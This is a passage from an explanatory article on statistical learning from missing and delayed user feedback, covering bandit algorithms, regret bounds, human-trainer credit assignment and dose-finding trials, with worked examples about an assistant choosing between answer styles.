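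Wei and colleagues apply the idea to decisions made in sequence, such as a course of treatment. When a patient skips a questionnaire, the hospital still records his next laboratory results, which can serve as the clue. Instead of estimating response propensities, their method uses the clue to assign each person a score, chosen so that the average score among people with the same reward equals that reward. For the assistant, the score is 1.5 for a user who returns and −1 for one who doesn't. The average is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1 among satisfied users and 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0 among dissatisfied users. These scores are not realistic rewards for individuals, but weighted by shares of all users, the silent users' scores add up to 0.588 × 1.5 − 0.252 × 1 = 0.63. Adding the 7% who reported being satisfied again gives 70%.

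In simulations with 20% to 80% of the rewards missing, the error of this method kept shrinking as the data grew, while the errors of the naive method and a weighting method levelled off. Wei and colleagues also tested it on the complete records of 13,943 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They removed some of the rewards, and their method came closest to the result from the full data. This test may have been easy because the reward was the change in an organ-failure score, which was also among the recorded measurements. The next record may therefore nearly reveal the missing reward, whereas a user's return reveals much less.

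### How the clue can mislead

The calculation goes wrong if people who reply return more or less often than equally satisfied people who don't. Keen users, for instance, may both rate more answers and come back more often. Suppose true satisfaction is still 70% and silent users still return at rates of 80% and 40%, but users who replied return at 90% and 50%. The equations become

0.063a + 0.045b = 0.588

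0.007a + 0.045b = 0.252,

which give a = 6 and an estimate of 7 × 0.07 = 49%. The operator would wrongly prefer style B. If users who replied return 10 percentage points less often than silent ones instead, perhaps because the rating request annoyed them, the estimate is 91%, which is the upper worst-case bound.

The data usually don't show when the assumption is false. A difference of 15 points in that second direction would show it, because b would be negative, but 49% looks plausible. An assistant can also cause the problem itself. If it apologizes after every thumbs-down, the apology may persuade some dissatisfied users to return, but those who stayed silent never see it.

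A clue that barely tracks satisfaction fails in a different way, because small chance errors in the shares produce large errors in the estimate. If 62% of satisfied users and 58% of dissatisfied ones return, for example, the two equations are nearly the same. With return rates of 80% and 40%, the standard error of the estimate is about 9 percentage points after 1,000 conversations and under 1 point after 100,000. With 62% and 58%, the operator would need about 140 times as many conversations for the same precision. If both groups returned equally often, the estimate would be impossible with any amount of data.

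*Semiparametric Difference-in-Differences Estimation With Missing Not at Random Data* (2026) notes that the clue also needs at least as many distinct values as the missing outcome. A yes-or-no clue such as returning can separate satisfied users from dissatisfied ones, but it can't determine a five-star rating. The number of days until the user returns might be enough. *Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding from Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2023) adds that this requirement, unlike the one about replying, concerns only observed data and can be checked. Among users who replied, the assistant's operator can compare how often satisfied and dissatisfied ones return.

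Chen and colleagues show that a clue with too few values can still narrow the worst-case bounds. Each value of the clue adds an equation like the two above, and the operator finds the lowest and highest averages that satisfy all of them. Further clues can only narrow the range if they meet the same condition.

The clues in this study come from language models that read customer-service chats and judge, for example, whether the customer's problem was solved. These judgements don't replace the missing ratings, and they don't have to be accurate. They can be too favourable without doing harm, as long as they are equally favourable for customers who hold the same opinion, whether or not those customers left a rating. In partly simulated experiments with real chats, the resulting ranges were about 89% narrower than the worst-case bounds, and yes-or-no clues worked about as well as finer ones.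 The midpoints of the ranges were about 41% closer to the truth than the estimates of standard methods for MNAR data.

Chen and colleagues advise against giving the model a customer's history or demographic details. These may improve its guesses about satisfaction, but they may also reveal how inclined the customer is to leave ratings, which would violate the condition the method depends on.

### A bandit learner for MNAR feedback

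Mahrooghi and colleagues build the auxiliary-variable calculation into a version of UCB. The learner first tries every arm (log T)² times. After that, it solves the equations for each arm before every decision and uses the corrected averages, with a larger bonus, in place of the naive ones. The method rests on three assumptions:

- Given the arm and the judgement, the clue is unrelated to whether the person replies.
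- The clue distinguishes all the possible judgements.
- For each arm, the operator knows an upper limit C on the "condition number" of the equations, which measures how much they can magnify small errors in the data.

For style A, the condition number is about 3 when the return rates are 80% and 40%, and about 34 when they are 62% and 58%. The operator has to set the limit before seeing how well the clue works for a new style.

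For sufficiently large T, the expected regret is at most of the order of

√(α T log T × ΣS²),

where the sum runs over the arms. For each arm, S is the larger of

LC / (γ‖Θ‖) and K / (γ√q).

L is the number of possible judgements, K is the number of values of the clue, γ is the lowest reply rate for any judgement, and q is the overall reply rate. Θ is the table of replies by clue and judgement, and ‖Θ‖ is its largest row total.

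The bound grows roughly as √T, so regret grows more slowly than T even though silence depends on the judgement. But the bound is very large at realistic reply rates. With style A's figures, S is about 710, and the bound is nearly 300 times as large as it would be if the same 16% of users replied at random. For two arms like style A, with a gap of 0.1 and α = 2, the assistant would need about 4.5 billion conversations before the bound fell below the regret from always using the worse style, even if the constant that the bound leaves out is only 1.

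The simulation's conditions were much easier. It had ten arms, five possible judgements and a clue with five values, and it ran ten times for 100,000 rounds each. Every judgement had a reply rate between 50% and 100%. Mahrooghi and colleagues report that the learner adapted well and kept its regret low. But with the bonus they print and rewards scaled as the theorem requires, the learner would still be using inferior arms in most rounds, so the simulation presumably used a smaller bonus or a different scale. They acknowledge that solving the equations takes a lot of data and computation, and they leave judgements on a continuous scale to future work.

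### Varying the assumption

An operator who can't defend one assumption can try a range of them and see when the decision changes, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. Miao and colleagues describe earlier work that fixes the strength of the link between the outcome and its going missing, and then estimates the average for a range of strengths. With a yes-or-no judgement, the earlier rule for visible odds is enough. Let r be the number of times as often that dissatisfied users reply as satisfied ones. For style A, the true odds of satisfaction are then r times the visible odds of 70 to 90:

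| r | Implied satisfaction with style A |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 80% |

To compare two styles, the operator needs only the ratio of their r values, not the values themselves. Style B's visible odds are 60 to 40, so style A is better if its r is more than 1.93 times B's. The operator can then ask whether a wrong answer in the short style provokes that many more complaints. Evidence from other platforms is a poor guide to this, and following up with some of the silent users would be better.

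The assumption behind an auxiliary variable can be varied too. Wei and colleagues recommend this as a next step for their own method, because unrecorded factors may influence which rewards go missing. Chen and colleagues have worked out a way to do it. They consider people who hold the same judgement and let the odds of silence at each value of the clue differ from that group's overall odds by up to a chosen factor. Applied to the assistant's return rates, this gives the following ranges:

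| Largest factor allowed | Possible satisfaction with style A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 1.1 | 65% to 75% |
| 1.25 | 56% to 81% |
| 1.5 | 39% to 91% |

If style B's 60% is correct, style A stays ahead up to a factor of about 1.19. At 1.5, the upper end of the range returns to the worst-case bound, and the lower end falls below the naive average. A factor of 1.5 is not extreme, since it means satisfied users who return might reply at a rate between 7% and 14% instead of exactly 10%.

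## What does a delay cost when it says nothing about the judgement?

Late feedback is a much smaller problem than missing feedback when good and bad judgements take equally long to arrive, because the delay then doesn't bias the learner's estimates.

A delay changes the order in which the learner receives users' judgements of style A. If the delay is unrelated to the judgements, this is like shuffling cards face down, and the first 100 judgements to arrive are still a fair sample. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, prove this for bandit learners. Delays can be longer for one arm than for another without causing bias, because the learner averages each arm separately. Within an arm, however, they must be unrelated to the judgement. If users with hard questions reply later and are less often satisfied, the early replies make style A look too good,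 and the learner has to average each level of difficulty separately.

### A cost that hardly grows

Joulani and colleagues also show how to adapt an ordinary bandit learner to late feedback. An outer program keeps a queue of replies for each arm. When the learner asks for style A and a reply about style A is waiting, the program passes it on at once. If the queue is empty, the program uses style A in real conversations until a reply arrives. The learner therefore works as if there were no delay, and the only extra cost comes from the conversations that the program starts while it waits. For each arm, these can't outnumber the most judgements that are outstanding at any one time. This gives

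regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ gap(a) × G(a),

where the sum runs over the arms and G(a) is the expected value of that largest number for arm a.

Suppose the assistant chooses between two styles with a gap of 0.1, and judgements arrive after 1,000 further conversations on average. Over a million conversations, G is at most about 1,260 by Joulani and colleagues' formula, so the delay reduces the number of satisfied users by at most 126. Over a billion conversations, that limit rises only to 133. UCB has the same extra term in its regret bound if it uses only the judgements that have arrived. Without delay, its regret over a million conversations is guaranteed to be at most about 1,106, so the delay adds about a ninth to the bound.

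The harm from a delay depends on how many decisions the learner makes while it waits, not on how long it waits. If every judgement takes a day to arrive, a service with 100,000 conversations a day could end up with 10,000 fewer satisfied users, and one with 100 conversations a day could end up with ten fewer. In both cases, this loss occurs once, not every day.

### UCB and successive elimination

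With K arms and a fixed delay of d decisions, the extra loss can reach the order of K × d, because each inferior arm may at some point have d judgements outstanding. Lancewicki and colleagues prove that UCB can lose this much. In their example, the best arm always earns the full reward and every other arm earns it half the time. UCB begins by trying each arm once, and about half of the inferior arms succeed, so they look as good as the best one. UCB picks one of these inferior arms and keeps using it until its second result arrives, d decisions later. This result reduces the arm's bonus, so UCB moves on to the next promising arm and uses it d times too.

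A simpler rule called successive elimination avoids this. It uses all the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its highest plausible average is below another arm's lowest plausible average. While results on one arm are delayed, it collects results on the others. To get m results for each of K arms, it needs about Km + d decisions, whereas UCB may need K(m + d). With 20 arms, 50 results per arm and a delay of 1,000, that is 2,000 decisions against 21,000.

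Lancewicki and colleagues compared the two rules in simulations with 20 arms, whose average rewards they drew at random between 0.25 and 0.75. They tried a range of fixed delays and averaged the results over 100 runs of 200,000 decisions each. UCB did better without a delay, but its regret rose as the delay grew, while that of successive elimination changed little. The two rules had equal regret at a delay of about 200, a thousandth of the length of a run. This point depends on the number of arms and the gaps between their average rewards, so 200 is not a general threshold. With two arms, K × d is only twice d, so UCB's disadvantage under delay is smaller.

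No rule can entirely avoid the loss from delay, because the learner has no evidence about which arm is better until the first judgement arrives. For the first d decisions, it can do no better than guess.

### When some judgements never arrive

The bound of Joulani and colleagues is no help if some users never reply. The number of outstanding judgements then grows for as long as the learner runs, and the bound grows with it. Lancewicki and colleagues replace the average delay with a quantile. Let d(q) be the number of decisions within which at least a share q of the judgements arrive, even for the slowest arm. For successive elimination,

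regret ≤ (325 / q) × Σ log T / gap(a) + 4 × d(q),

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. The bound holds for every q, so the best choice counts, and the learner doesn't need to know it.

The bound depends only on how soon a share q of the judgements arrive, not on when or whether the rest do. Suppose half of the users reply within 200 conversations and the other half never do. The average delay is infinite, but setting q = ½ only doubles the bound's first term and adds 800. The first term doubles because the learner needs twice as many conversations to get the same number of replies. The bound requires feedback to be missing completely at random (MCAR) within each arm.

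The constants in the bound are large, however. With a reply rate of 10% and a gap of 0.1 between two styles, the bound is larger than the loss from always using the worse style for about the first 5 million conversations. Another version in the same paper has smaller constants, which reduce this to about 1.1 million. The bounds are more useful for showing how the loss depends on the delay than for predicting how large the loss will be.

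Taking turns is also wasteful when people rarely reply about the best arm, because the learner keeps using the inferior arms while it waits for evidence. Lancewicki and colleagues therefore propose a version that works in phases and stops using an arm for the rest of a phase once it has enough replies about that arm. In a simulation with ten arms, where feedback always arrived for the inferior arms but only a tenth of the time for the best one, the phased version had lower regret because it used only the best arm for long stretches.

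### Delays in any pattern

These guarantees assume random delays, but real ones can come in bursts, for instance when an outage holds back a day's ratings. Theorists therefore also study adversarial delays, which may follow any pattern. If the arms' average rewards stay constant, the algorithm in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) limits the extra regret to roughly the largest number of outstanding judgements times the average gap. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) proves that the largest number outstanding also limits the extra regret when arms share features, so that feedback on one arm gives information about the others.

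When the options form a continuous range, as with the length of an answer, Liu, Chen and Huang (2026) show in *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* that delays add at most about √D to the regret, ignoring logarithmic factors, where D is the sum of all the delays. This is close to the earlier kind of bound when the delays form a single backlog. For m judgements to be outstanding at once, their delays must be at least 1, 2, 3 and so on up to m, which add up to about m²/2. A total delay of D therefore can't leave more than about √(2D) judgements outstanding. When the delays are spread evenly, the √D bound is much looser. For example, a constant delay of 1,000 over a million decisions leaves only 1,000 judgements outstanding, but √D is about 31,600.

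Delays do more harm if users' tastes can also change in any pattern, because a late judgement may describe a preference that no longer holds. Joulani and colleagues found that a delay then multiplies the regret instead of adding a fixed amount. With a constant delay, the unavoidable part of the extra regret grows with √T for as long as the learner runs.

### Feedback that doesn't say what it judges

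All these results require the learner to know which arm a judgement concerns. A learner that chooses by situation needs to know the exact decision, so that it can connect the judgement with the user's question. *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (Moghimi, Jose and Moothedath, 2025) studies learners that use a neural network to predict rewards from the situation. When a late reward arrives, the program matches it to the original decision and trains the network on that pair. Delay again adds a separate term to the regret bound, but the guarantee assumes that very long delays are rare, so it does not cover users who never reply.

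Sometimes nobody records which decision a piece of feedback belongs to. A shop may know how many sales it made each hour but not which advertisement led to each sale. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that sees only the sum of the rewards arriving in each round. If the learner switched arms every round, it could not tell which arm had produced which reward.

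They solve this by using each arm for a long stretch of rounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average delay is 50 rounds, about 50 rewards from earlier rounds arrive during a stretch and about 50 of its own arrive after it ends, so the total is off by at most about 50. That error can shift the average by 0.1 over 500 rounds, which is enough to hide the gap between the assistant's two styles, but by only 0.01 over 5,000 rounds.

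The algorithm compares the arms after each round of stretches and drops those that are clearly worse. As the remaining arms become more alike, the rewards that spill into a stretch increasingly resemble those that spill out of it, and the errors mostly cancel. Two versions of the algorithm insert a filler stretch between phases and discard its data, to keep late rewards from one phase out of the next. Making the stretches long enough requires knowing the average delay or an upper limit on it.

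With this knowledge, the regret bound is nearly the same as when every reward comes with its arm's name. Pike-Burke and colleagues simulated two arms with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 over 250,000 rounds, and compared their algorithm with Joulani and colleagues' queue-based method, which was given the arm's name with each reward. The ratio of the two regrets settled at a constant, as the theory predicts, but the algorithm without the names had higher regret. In one case with widely varying delays, it had only just dropped the worse arm when the simulation ended.

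*Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Garg and Akash, 2019) extends the method to rewards that arrive in instalments, such as the gradual benefit of a medicine. Playing one arm for a long stretch works here too, because only the instalments near the start and end of the stretch get mixed up with those of another arm.

### When a late "bad" punishes the wrong action

Long stretches are impractical when a person trains a program in real time. A game-playing program may make several moves a second, and it has often made more moves by the time the trainer reacts. The trainer presses "good" or "bad" without saying which move the judgement is about.

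Suppose a beginner in a maze keeps taking a step away from the goal and then a step back towards it. The trainer marks each wrong step −1 and each right step +1. A mark arrives at once with probability 0.3, one step later with probability 0.6 and two steps later with probability 0.1, whether it is good or bad. If the program credits every mark to its latest step, the wrong step receives on average

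0.3 × (−1) + 0.6 × (+1) + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.2,

and the right step receives −0.2. Every mark was correct and the delay was unrelated to the judgement, yet the program learns to walk away from the goal. The "bad" for each mistake usually lands on the step that corrects it. If right and wrong steps came in random order, their averages would have the correct signs but only 30% of the true size.

TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, spreads each mark over several recent steps. It models the trainer's reaction time with a probability distribution inspired by research on how quickly people respond in visual search tasks, according to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Each step's share of the mark is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step. Suppose a reaction takes between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, with every time equally likely, and each step lasts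 0.3 seconds. If the trainer presses "bad" just as a step ends, that step gets 1/6 of the blame, the one before it gets 1/2, and the one before that gets 1/3. When several marks fall on the same step, TAMER adds up their shares, as *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) explains.

Spreading each mark over several steps barely helps the beginner who steps back and forth. If the shares follow the true delay probabilities, the wrong step's average is −0.04, which has the right sign. If each of the last three steps gets an equal share, the average is +0.07, which has the wrong sign.

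*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes another way to use the same probabilities. The program predicts a value for every step and adjusts the predictions until their weighted sum matches the marks it receives. In the maze example, this recovers the true values of −1 and +1 if the delay probabilities are right, but equal weights give the wrong step a value of +0.6. The strict alternation of good and bad steps in this example is an extreme case, and both methods get the signs right when the order is random. Still, a poor model of reaction times can seriously distort learning, and the 2021 review calls the best choice of distribution unclear and largely unexplored. Many programs assume that all delays up to the average human reaction time are equally likely.

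### Trainers who are late, silent or gone

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when a trainer's marks are late or missing, and when the trainer eventually leaves. Marks from their simulated trainers arrived with the delay probabilities in the maze example. The learners that allowed for delay assumed instead that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely. The trainers also skipped marks at random, and in some runs they stopped for good after 30 games.

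One task was a maze of eight by eight squares, in which the trainer marked a move as good if it reduced the distance to the goal. In the other, a taxi had to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. Both games also had a score of their own, which rewarded the program for finishing and charged it for every step. The researchers compared four learners, with 30 runs for each setting:

- DQN (deep Q-network) learned from the game's score alone.
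- A second version of DQN added the trainer's marks to the score as they arrived.
- Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER with a neural network, learned from the marks alone and applied each one to several recent moves.
- DQN-TAMER learned one set of predictions from the score and another from the marks, and chose moves by a weighted sum of the two.

In the maze, adding the marks to the score helped when they arrived at once. When they were late, this learner did about as well as DQN alone. Arakawa and colleagues also warn that late marks can do harm if a program treats them as immediate, as in the example of the beginner, but they describe only a lost benefit in the maze. Less frequent marks slowed every learner that used them, especially Deep TAMER, which also stopped improving once the trainer had left.

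DQN-TAMER did best overall and kept improving after the trainer left. It relied on the trainer's marks early on and gradually shifted to the game's score, with the weight on the marks halving about every 6,900 steps. This protects a learner only if it has a second source of reward that doesn't depend on the trainer. An assistant whose success depends on what its users think has no such source when they stop replying.

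The simulated trainers were also easier to learn from than many real people. They were as quick to criticize as to praise, skipped good and bad moves equally often, and stopped giving feedback at a fixed time whether or not the program had improved. Real trainers may fall silent because the program has improved, as MacGlashan and colleagues suggest, and these simulations don't test that. Arakawa and colleagues used a real person's facial expressions as feedback to train a small robot car, and report that it learned to find its way through a maze. But this was a demonstration, with no comparison to show how much the person's delays had impaired its learning.

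## What happens when good and bad judgements arrive at different speeds?

The simulated trainers in the maze criticized as quickly as they praised, but real people often don't. A user who spots a wrong answer may complain at once, while a user who follows good advice may need a week to find out that it was good. This delay is reward-dependent, meaning that its length is related to whether the judgement is good or bad. Even if every judgement eventually arrives, the ones the learner has at any given moment are a biased sample.

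### Why a new version looks worse than the old one

Suppose an assistant satisfies 70% of its users, and its developers replace it with a version that satisfies 75%. Each day 100 people use the new version and all of them eventually judge it, but complaints arrive after one day and approvals after seven.

| Days since release | Complaints received | Approvals received | Visible satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
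| 7 | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| 14 | 325 | 525 | 62% |
| 28 | 675 | 1,575 | 70% |
| 56 | 1,375 | 3,675 | 73% |

The old version's figure is close to its true 70% because nearly all the judgements on it have arrived. The better version therefore looks worse for four weeks. Developers who decided after two weeks whether to keep a new version would reject any that satisfied fewer than about 81% of users.

They could avoid this by counting only conversations at least seven days old, provided they know that no judgement takes longer to arrive. They could also start both versions on the same day. If the delays are the same for both, the visible odds of satisfaction are wrong by the same factor for each version, so the better version still has the higher visible odds.

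Starting the arms on the same day doesn't help if their feedback delays differ. Errors in a short answer may be easy to spot, so complaints arrive before praise. A long, persuasive answer may get praise at once and complaints only after the user has acted on it. The early judgements then make the short style look worse than it is and the long style look better.

### Filling in outcomes that are still pending

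Cancer researchers face the same problem when they look for the highest dose of a drug that patients can tolerate. They choose each new patient's dose based on earlier patients' side effects. Liu, Yin and Yuan (2013) point out in *Bayesian data augmentation dose finding with continual reassessment method and delayed toxicity* that doctors learn of a severe side effect when it happens, but learn that a patient has avoided one only when the follow-up period ends. A trial that uses only the outcomes known so far therefore overestimates the danger and raises doses too cautiously.

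In one trial on cancer of the oesophagus, about three patients joined each month and each needed three months of follow-up. Suppose that 30% of patients have a severe side effect, which is equally likely to occur at any time in those three months. Nine patients have completed their follow-up and nine have joined since. On average, 2.7 of the first nine and 1.35 of the newer nine have had a severe side effect so far. The doctors then know the outcomes of 10.35 patients on average, and 4.05 of those outcomes, or 39%, are bad. The target in this trial was 30%, so the doctors might hold back a dose that met it exactly.

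This feedback is missing not at random (MNAR), but the researchers know why it is missing. An outcome is unknown only if the patient has had no severe side effect so far and the follow-up isn't over. If p is the true rate of side effects, a patient who has completed a share s of the follow-up without one will still have one with probability

(1 − s)p / ((1 − s)p + 1 − p).

With p = 0.3, this probability is 18% for a patient who is halfway through. The researchers can use these probabilities in place of the unknown outcomes. Liu and colleagues use a more flexible model of when side effects occur and draw the missing outcomes from it many times.

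Trial designers still don't rely on such estimates alone. *BE-BOIN* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that uses an approximation of the formula above, but the design pauses the search for a higher dose if fewer than 51% of the patients at the current dose have a known outcome, unless the observed side effects already warrant a lower dose. It also postpones any increase until every pending patient has completed at least a quarter of the follow-up.

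An online learner rarely knows this much about its delays. Its users have no fixed follow-up period, and some of them will never reply.

### Optimistic-pessimistic elimination

Lancewicki and colleagues designed a learner that needs no model of the delays. This variant of successive elimination, called optimistic-pessimistic successive elimination (OPSE), has a different way of calculating each arm's highest and lowest plausible average. After using all the remaining arms in turn, it does the following for each of them:

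1. It counts the number of times it has used the arm, m, and the number of reports it has received, n.
2. It adds up the reported rewards and divides by m. This is the pessimistic average, which treats every missing reward as 0.
3. It adds (m − n)/m to get the optimistic average, which treats every missing reward as 1.
4. It subtracts √(2 log T / m) from the pessimistic average and adds the same amount to the optimistic one, to allow for sampling error.
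5. It drops the arm if the resulting upper limit is below another arm's lower limit.

Suppose the learner has used an arm for 100 decisions and received 60 reports, of which 30 are positive. The naive average is 30/60, or 50%. The pessimistic average counts the 40 missing reports as negative, which gives 30/100, and the optimistic average counts them as positive, which gives 70/100. The interval therefore runs from 30% to 70% before allowing for sampling error. In a run of 60,000 decisions, that allowance adds 47 percentage points on each side after 100 uses of the arm, and 4.7 points after 10,000.

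The interval uses the worst-case bounds described earlier for silent users, but here it narrows as late reports come in. The learner needs only the arm each report is about, not the specific decision or the length of the delay.

The average of all the rewards, including the unreported ones, always lies between the pessimistic and optimistic averages. Apart from rare sampling errors, the learner therefore never drops the best arm. It can drop an inferior arm once the share of missing reports is small compared with the gap, which explains the form of the regret bound. Let d(a, q) be the number of decisions within which at least a share q of the judgements on arm a arrive. Then

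regret ≤ Σ 1166 log T / gap(a) + 4 log K × [max d(a, 1 − gap(a)/4) + d(best arm, 1 − smallest gap/4)],

where the sum and the maximum run over the inferior arms.

When the gap between the arms is 0.1, the bound depends on the time until 97.5% of the judgements have arrived. If delays are unrelated to the judgement, the first half of the replies is a fair sample, which is enough for the learner. If delays depend on the judgement, the slowest replies may all be good or all be bad, so the learner has to wait until too few are missing to change the order of the arms. If more than 2.5% of users never reply, that wait is infinite and the bound is useless. The bound also has large constants. With two arms and a gap of 0.1, for about the first 1.7 million decisions it exceeds the loss from always using the worse arm, even without delay.

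### An experiment with late successes

Lancewicki and colleagues tested OPSE on three arms over 60,000 rounds, with gaps between 0.15 and 0.25, and averaged the results of 100 runs. Successes from the best arm and failures from the other two took 5,000 rounds to arrive, while all other feedback arrived immediately. For the first 5,000 rounds, a learner therefore saw only failures from the best arm and only successes from the others.

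Ordinary successive elimination dropped the best arm and had linear regret. Under its formula, about 90 reports on each arm are enough to eliminate the best one, so this happens long before the first late report arrives. OPSE had lower regret than UCB, which favoured the inferior arms at first and never made up the loss.

UCB never drops an arm for good, but it can be slow to recover even after the late reports begin to arrive, because returning to the best arm soon makes that arm look worse. Suppose the best arm has a success rate of 60%, and UCB has used it for 100 decisions and received all the reports. UCB then uses it 100 more times. The 40 new failures are reported immediately but the 60 new successes are delayed, so the visible success rate falls from 60% to 60/140, or 43%. UCB is then likely to go back to the inferior arms, whose recent successes have arrived before their failures.

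OPSE avoids this problem, but it is slow to eliminate the worse arms. If the best arm succeeds 60% of the time and the other two 40%, the formulas above imply that OPSE would use all three equally for about 48,000 of the 60,000 rounds.

*Merit-based Fair Combinatorial Semi-Bandit with Unrestricted Feedback Delays* (2024) applies the same optimistic and pessimistic estimates to a harder problem, in which the learner chooses several arms at once and has to share its choices among them according to merit.

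### Two worlds that look alike

Some of this cost is unavoidable. Lancewicki and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations that no learner can tell apart until the late reports arrive. Arm 1 succeeds half of the time in both worlds. Arm 2 succeeds 40% of the time in the first world and 60% in the second. With a gap of 0.1, 1,000 uses of each arm produce these reports on average:

| | Immediate successes | Immediate failures | Late reports |
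|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, either world | 400 | 400 | 100 successes, 100 failures |
| Arm 2, first world | 400 | 400 | 200 failures |
| Arm 2, second world | 400 | 400 | 200 successes |

The immediate reports are the same for both arms in both worlds, and so is the number of reports still to come. Until the late reports arrive, any way of dividing decisions between the arms picks the worse arm at least half the time in one of the two worlds. If the late reports take 5,000 decisions to arrive, the learner loses at least ½ × 0.1 × 5,000 = 250 successes in that world.

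This lower bound multiplies the delay by the gap, but the bound for OPSE does not. Lancewicki and colleagues suspect that the factor belongs in both, which would mean that their bound for OPSE is looser than necessary when the gap is small.

### Learning without reports on the best arm

OPSE also depends on reports about the best arm. If these never arrive, the arm's pessimistic average stays at zero, and OPSE can't use it to rule out any other arm. Lancewicki and colleagues mention a variant of UCB that doesn't need these reports because it uses only the optimistic average, but its bound adds up the delays of all the inferior arms. They left open whether a learner could avoid both drawbacks, with a bound that depends only on the longest delay among the inferior arms.

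*Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) shows that this is largely possible. Han's algorithm, Balanced Historical Optimism (BHO), scores each arm by its optimistic average plus an allowance for sampling error, and keeps the lowest score the arm has ever had. This is safe because every earlier score was already an upper limit on the arm's true average. The arm with the highest score leads, and every arm whose score is within its own allowance of the leader's is a candidate. BHO then uses the candidate it has used least, so it waits for late reports on all the candidates at once, as successive elimination does. But BHO never drops an arm for good, so an arm can become a candidate again when the leader's score falls.

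Missing feedback can't push an arm's score below its true average, because BHO counts each missing reward as a success. The scores of inferior arms fall as reports of their failures come in. Suppose style A satisfies 70% of users but its users never reply, while style B satisfies 60% and every dissatisfied user complains. Style A's optimistic average stays at 100% and style B's approaches 60%. BHO settles on style A, the better style, without ever receiving the feedback it would need to estimate A's satisfaction rate.

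BHO's regret bound depends on unreported failures, not on unreported successes. Choose any number c between 0 and 1, and let W be the delay after which, for every inferior arm, the unreported failures make up at most c × gap of its uses. The regret is then at most of the order of

Σ log(KT) / ((1 − c)² × gap(a)) + W (log W)² / (1 − c).

BHO doesn't require c or W as inputs. The constants in front of the bound's two terms are in the thousands, so the bound shows what the regret depends on but gives a poor estimate of its size. For two arms, the regret bound of another of Han's algorithms also multiplies the delay by the gap, as Lancewicki and colleagues had conjectured.

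The condition on unreported failures is hard for a chatbot to meet. In the assistant example, 90 of every 1,000 users complained about style A and 40 complained about style B. Counting everyone else as satisfied gives 91% for A and 96% for B, so BHO would choose B, the worse style. The 360 dissatisfied users of B who said nothing are 36% of its users, far more than the true gap of 10 percentage points in satisfaction between the styles.

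BHO is better suited to tasks where people report errors but seldom confirm correct results. Han simulated this with four programs that recognize handwritten digits. People reported every error, but they confirmed correct answers from the two best programs either never or only 5% of the time. At 5%, a program that is right about 97.5% of the time appears only 66% accurate. After 65,536 rounds, a version of UCB that used naive averages had lost at least 33% more than a learner that used the four programs equally. BHO had lost only 19% as much as that learner.

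Such caution is wasteful when the naive averages are accurate in the long run. In tests of that kind with the same programs, UCB with naive averages lost 6% to 15% as much as equal use, and BHO lost about 40% as much.

Han also compared the learners under 59 simulated patterns of reporting. BHO had lower regret than OPSE in 56 of them and tied in the other three. When reports on the best arm never came, or covered only its failures, OPSE couldn't drop any arm and did no better than using every arm equally. In the 24 patterns where the best arm's failures were reported but its successes were not, ordinary successive elimination dropped that arm in all 768 runs.

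BHO's balancing is less clearly worthwhile. A simpler rule that calculates the same scores but always uses the leading arm beat BHO in 40 of the 59 patterns. In separate tests with fixed delays, BHO had the lowest regret of all the learners only when there were at least 16 arms and reports on the inferior ones came 2,048 rounds late.

### When hidden feedback is as large as the gap

Lancewicki and colleagues' open question was about the time by which all of an inferior arm's reports have arrived, except for a share equal to that arm's gap. Han proves that no learner can have a general guarantee at exactly that level, because which arm is best may depend on reports that never arrive.

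Two styles might each get the same feedback, with 50% of users reporting that they are satisfied, 40% reporting that they are not, and 10% never replying. If the silent users of the first style are all satisfied and those of the second are all dissatisfied, the first style satisfies 60% of its users and the second 50%. If the silent users are the other way round, the second style satisfies 60% and the first 50%.

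The gap is 0.1 in both worlds and the reports are identical. Under any rule, the learner loses an average of at least 0.05 satisfied users per conversation in one of the worlds, so its regret is linear. In the two worlds that Lancewicki and colleagues constructed, the late reports eventually show which world the learner is in, but here no report ever does, even though 90% of users reply at once.

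The problem also gets harder as the hidden share approaches the gap. Han proves that the factor 1/(1 − c)² in the bound is unavoidable in general. With a gap of 0.1, a hidden share of 5% can make learning about 4 times as hard as it is with complete feedback, and a hidden share of 9% about 100 times as hard.

These are worst cases, and a learner can sometimes succeed beyond the threshold. Suppose the best arm succeeds 75% of the time and all its results are reported. Another arm succeeds 50% of the time, and 30% of its uses are failures that nobody reports, which exceeds the gap of 25 percentage points between the arms. BHO's optimistic average for the inferior arm is 80%, so BHO picks it. The naive average is 50/70, or 71%, which is also too high but still ranks the arms correctly. When an arm's successes go unreported instead, the naive average is the misleading one. A learner that sees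 only the reports can't tell whether the missing results are successes or failures.

### Options that share features

Reward-dependent delays do more harm when a learner uses feedback on one option to estimate the reward of another. In a linear bandit, each option's average reward is a weighted sum of its features. An assistant might describe each possible answer by its length, tone and number of examples, and use ratings of one answer to predict satisfaction with all the others.

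When delays are unrelated to the judgement, they add regret in a linear bandit on the order of the largest average delay, regardless of the number of features. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that when delays depend on the reward, this extra regret can be larger by a factor of the square root of the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 features, the same delays could add about ten times as much regret.

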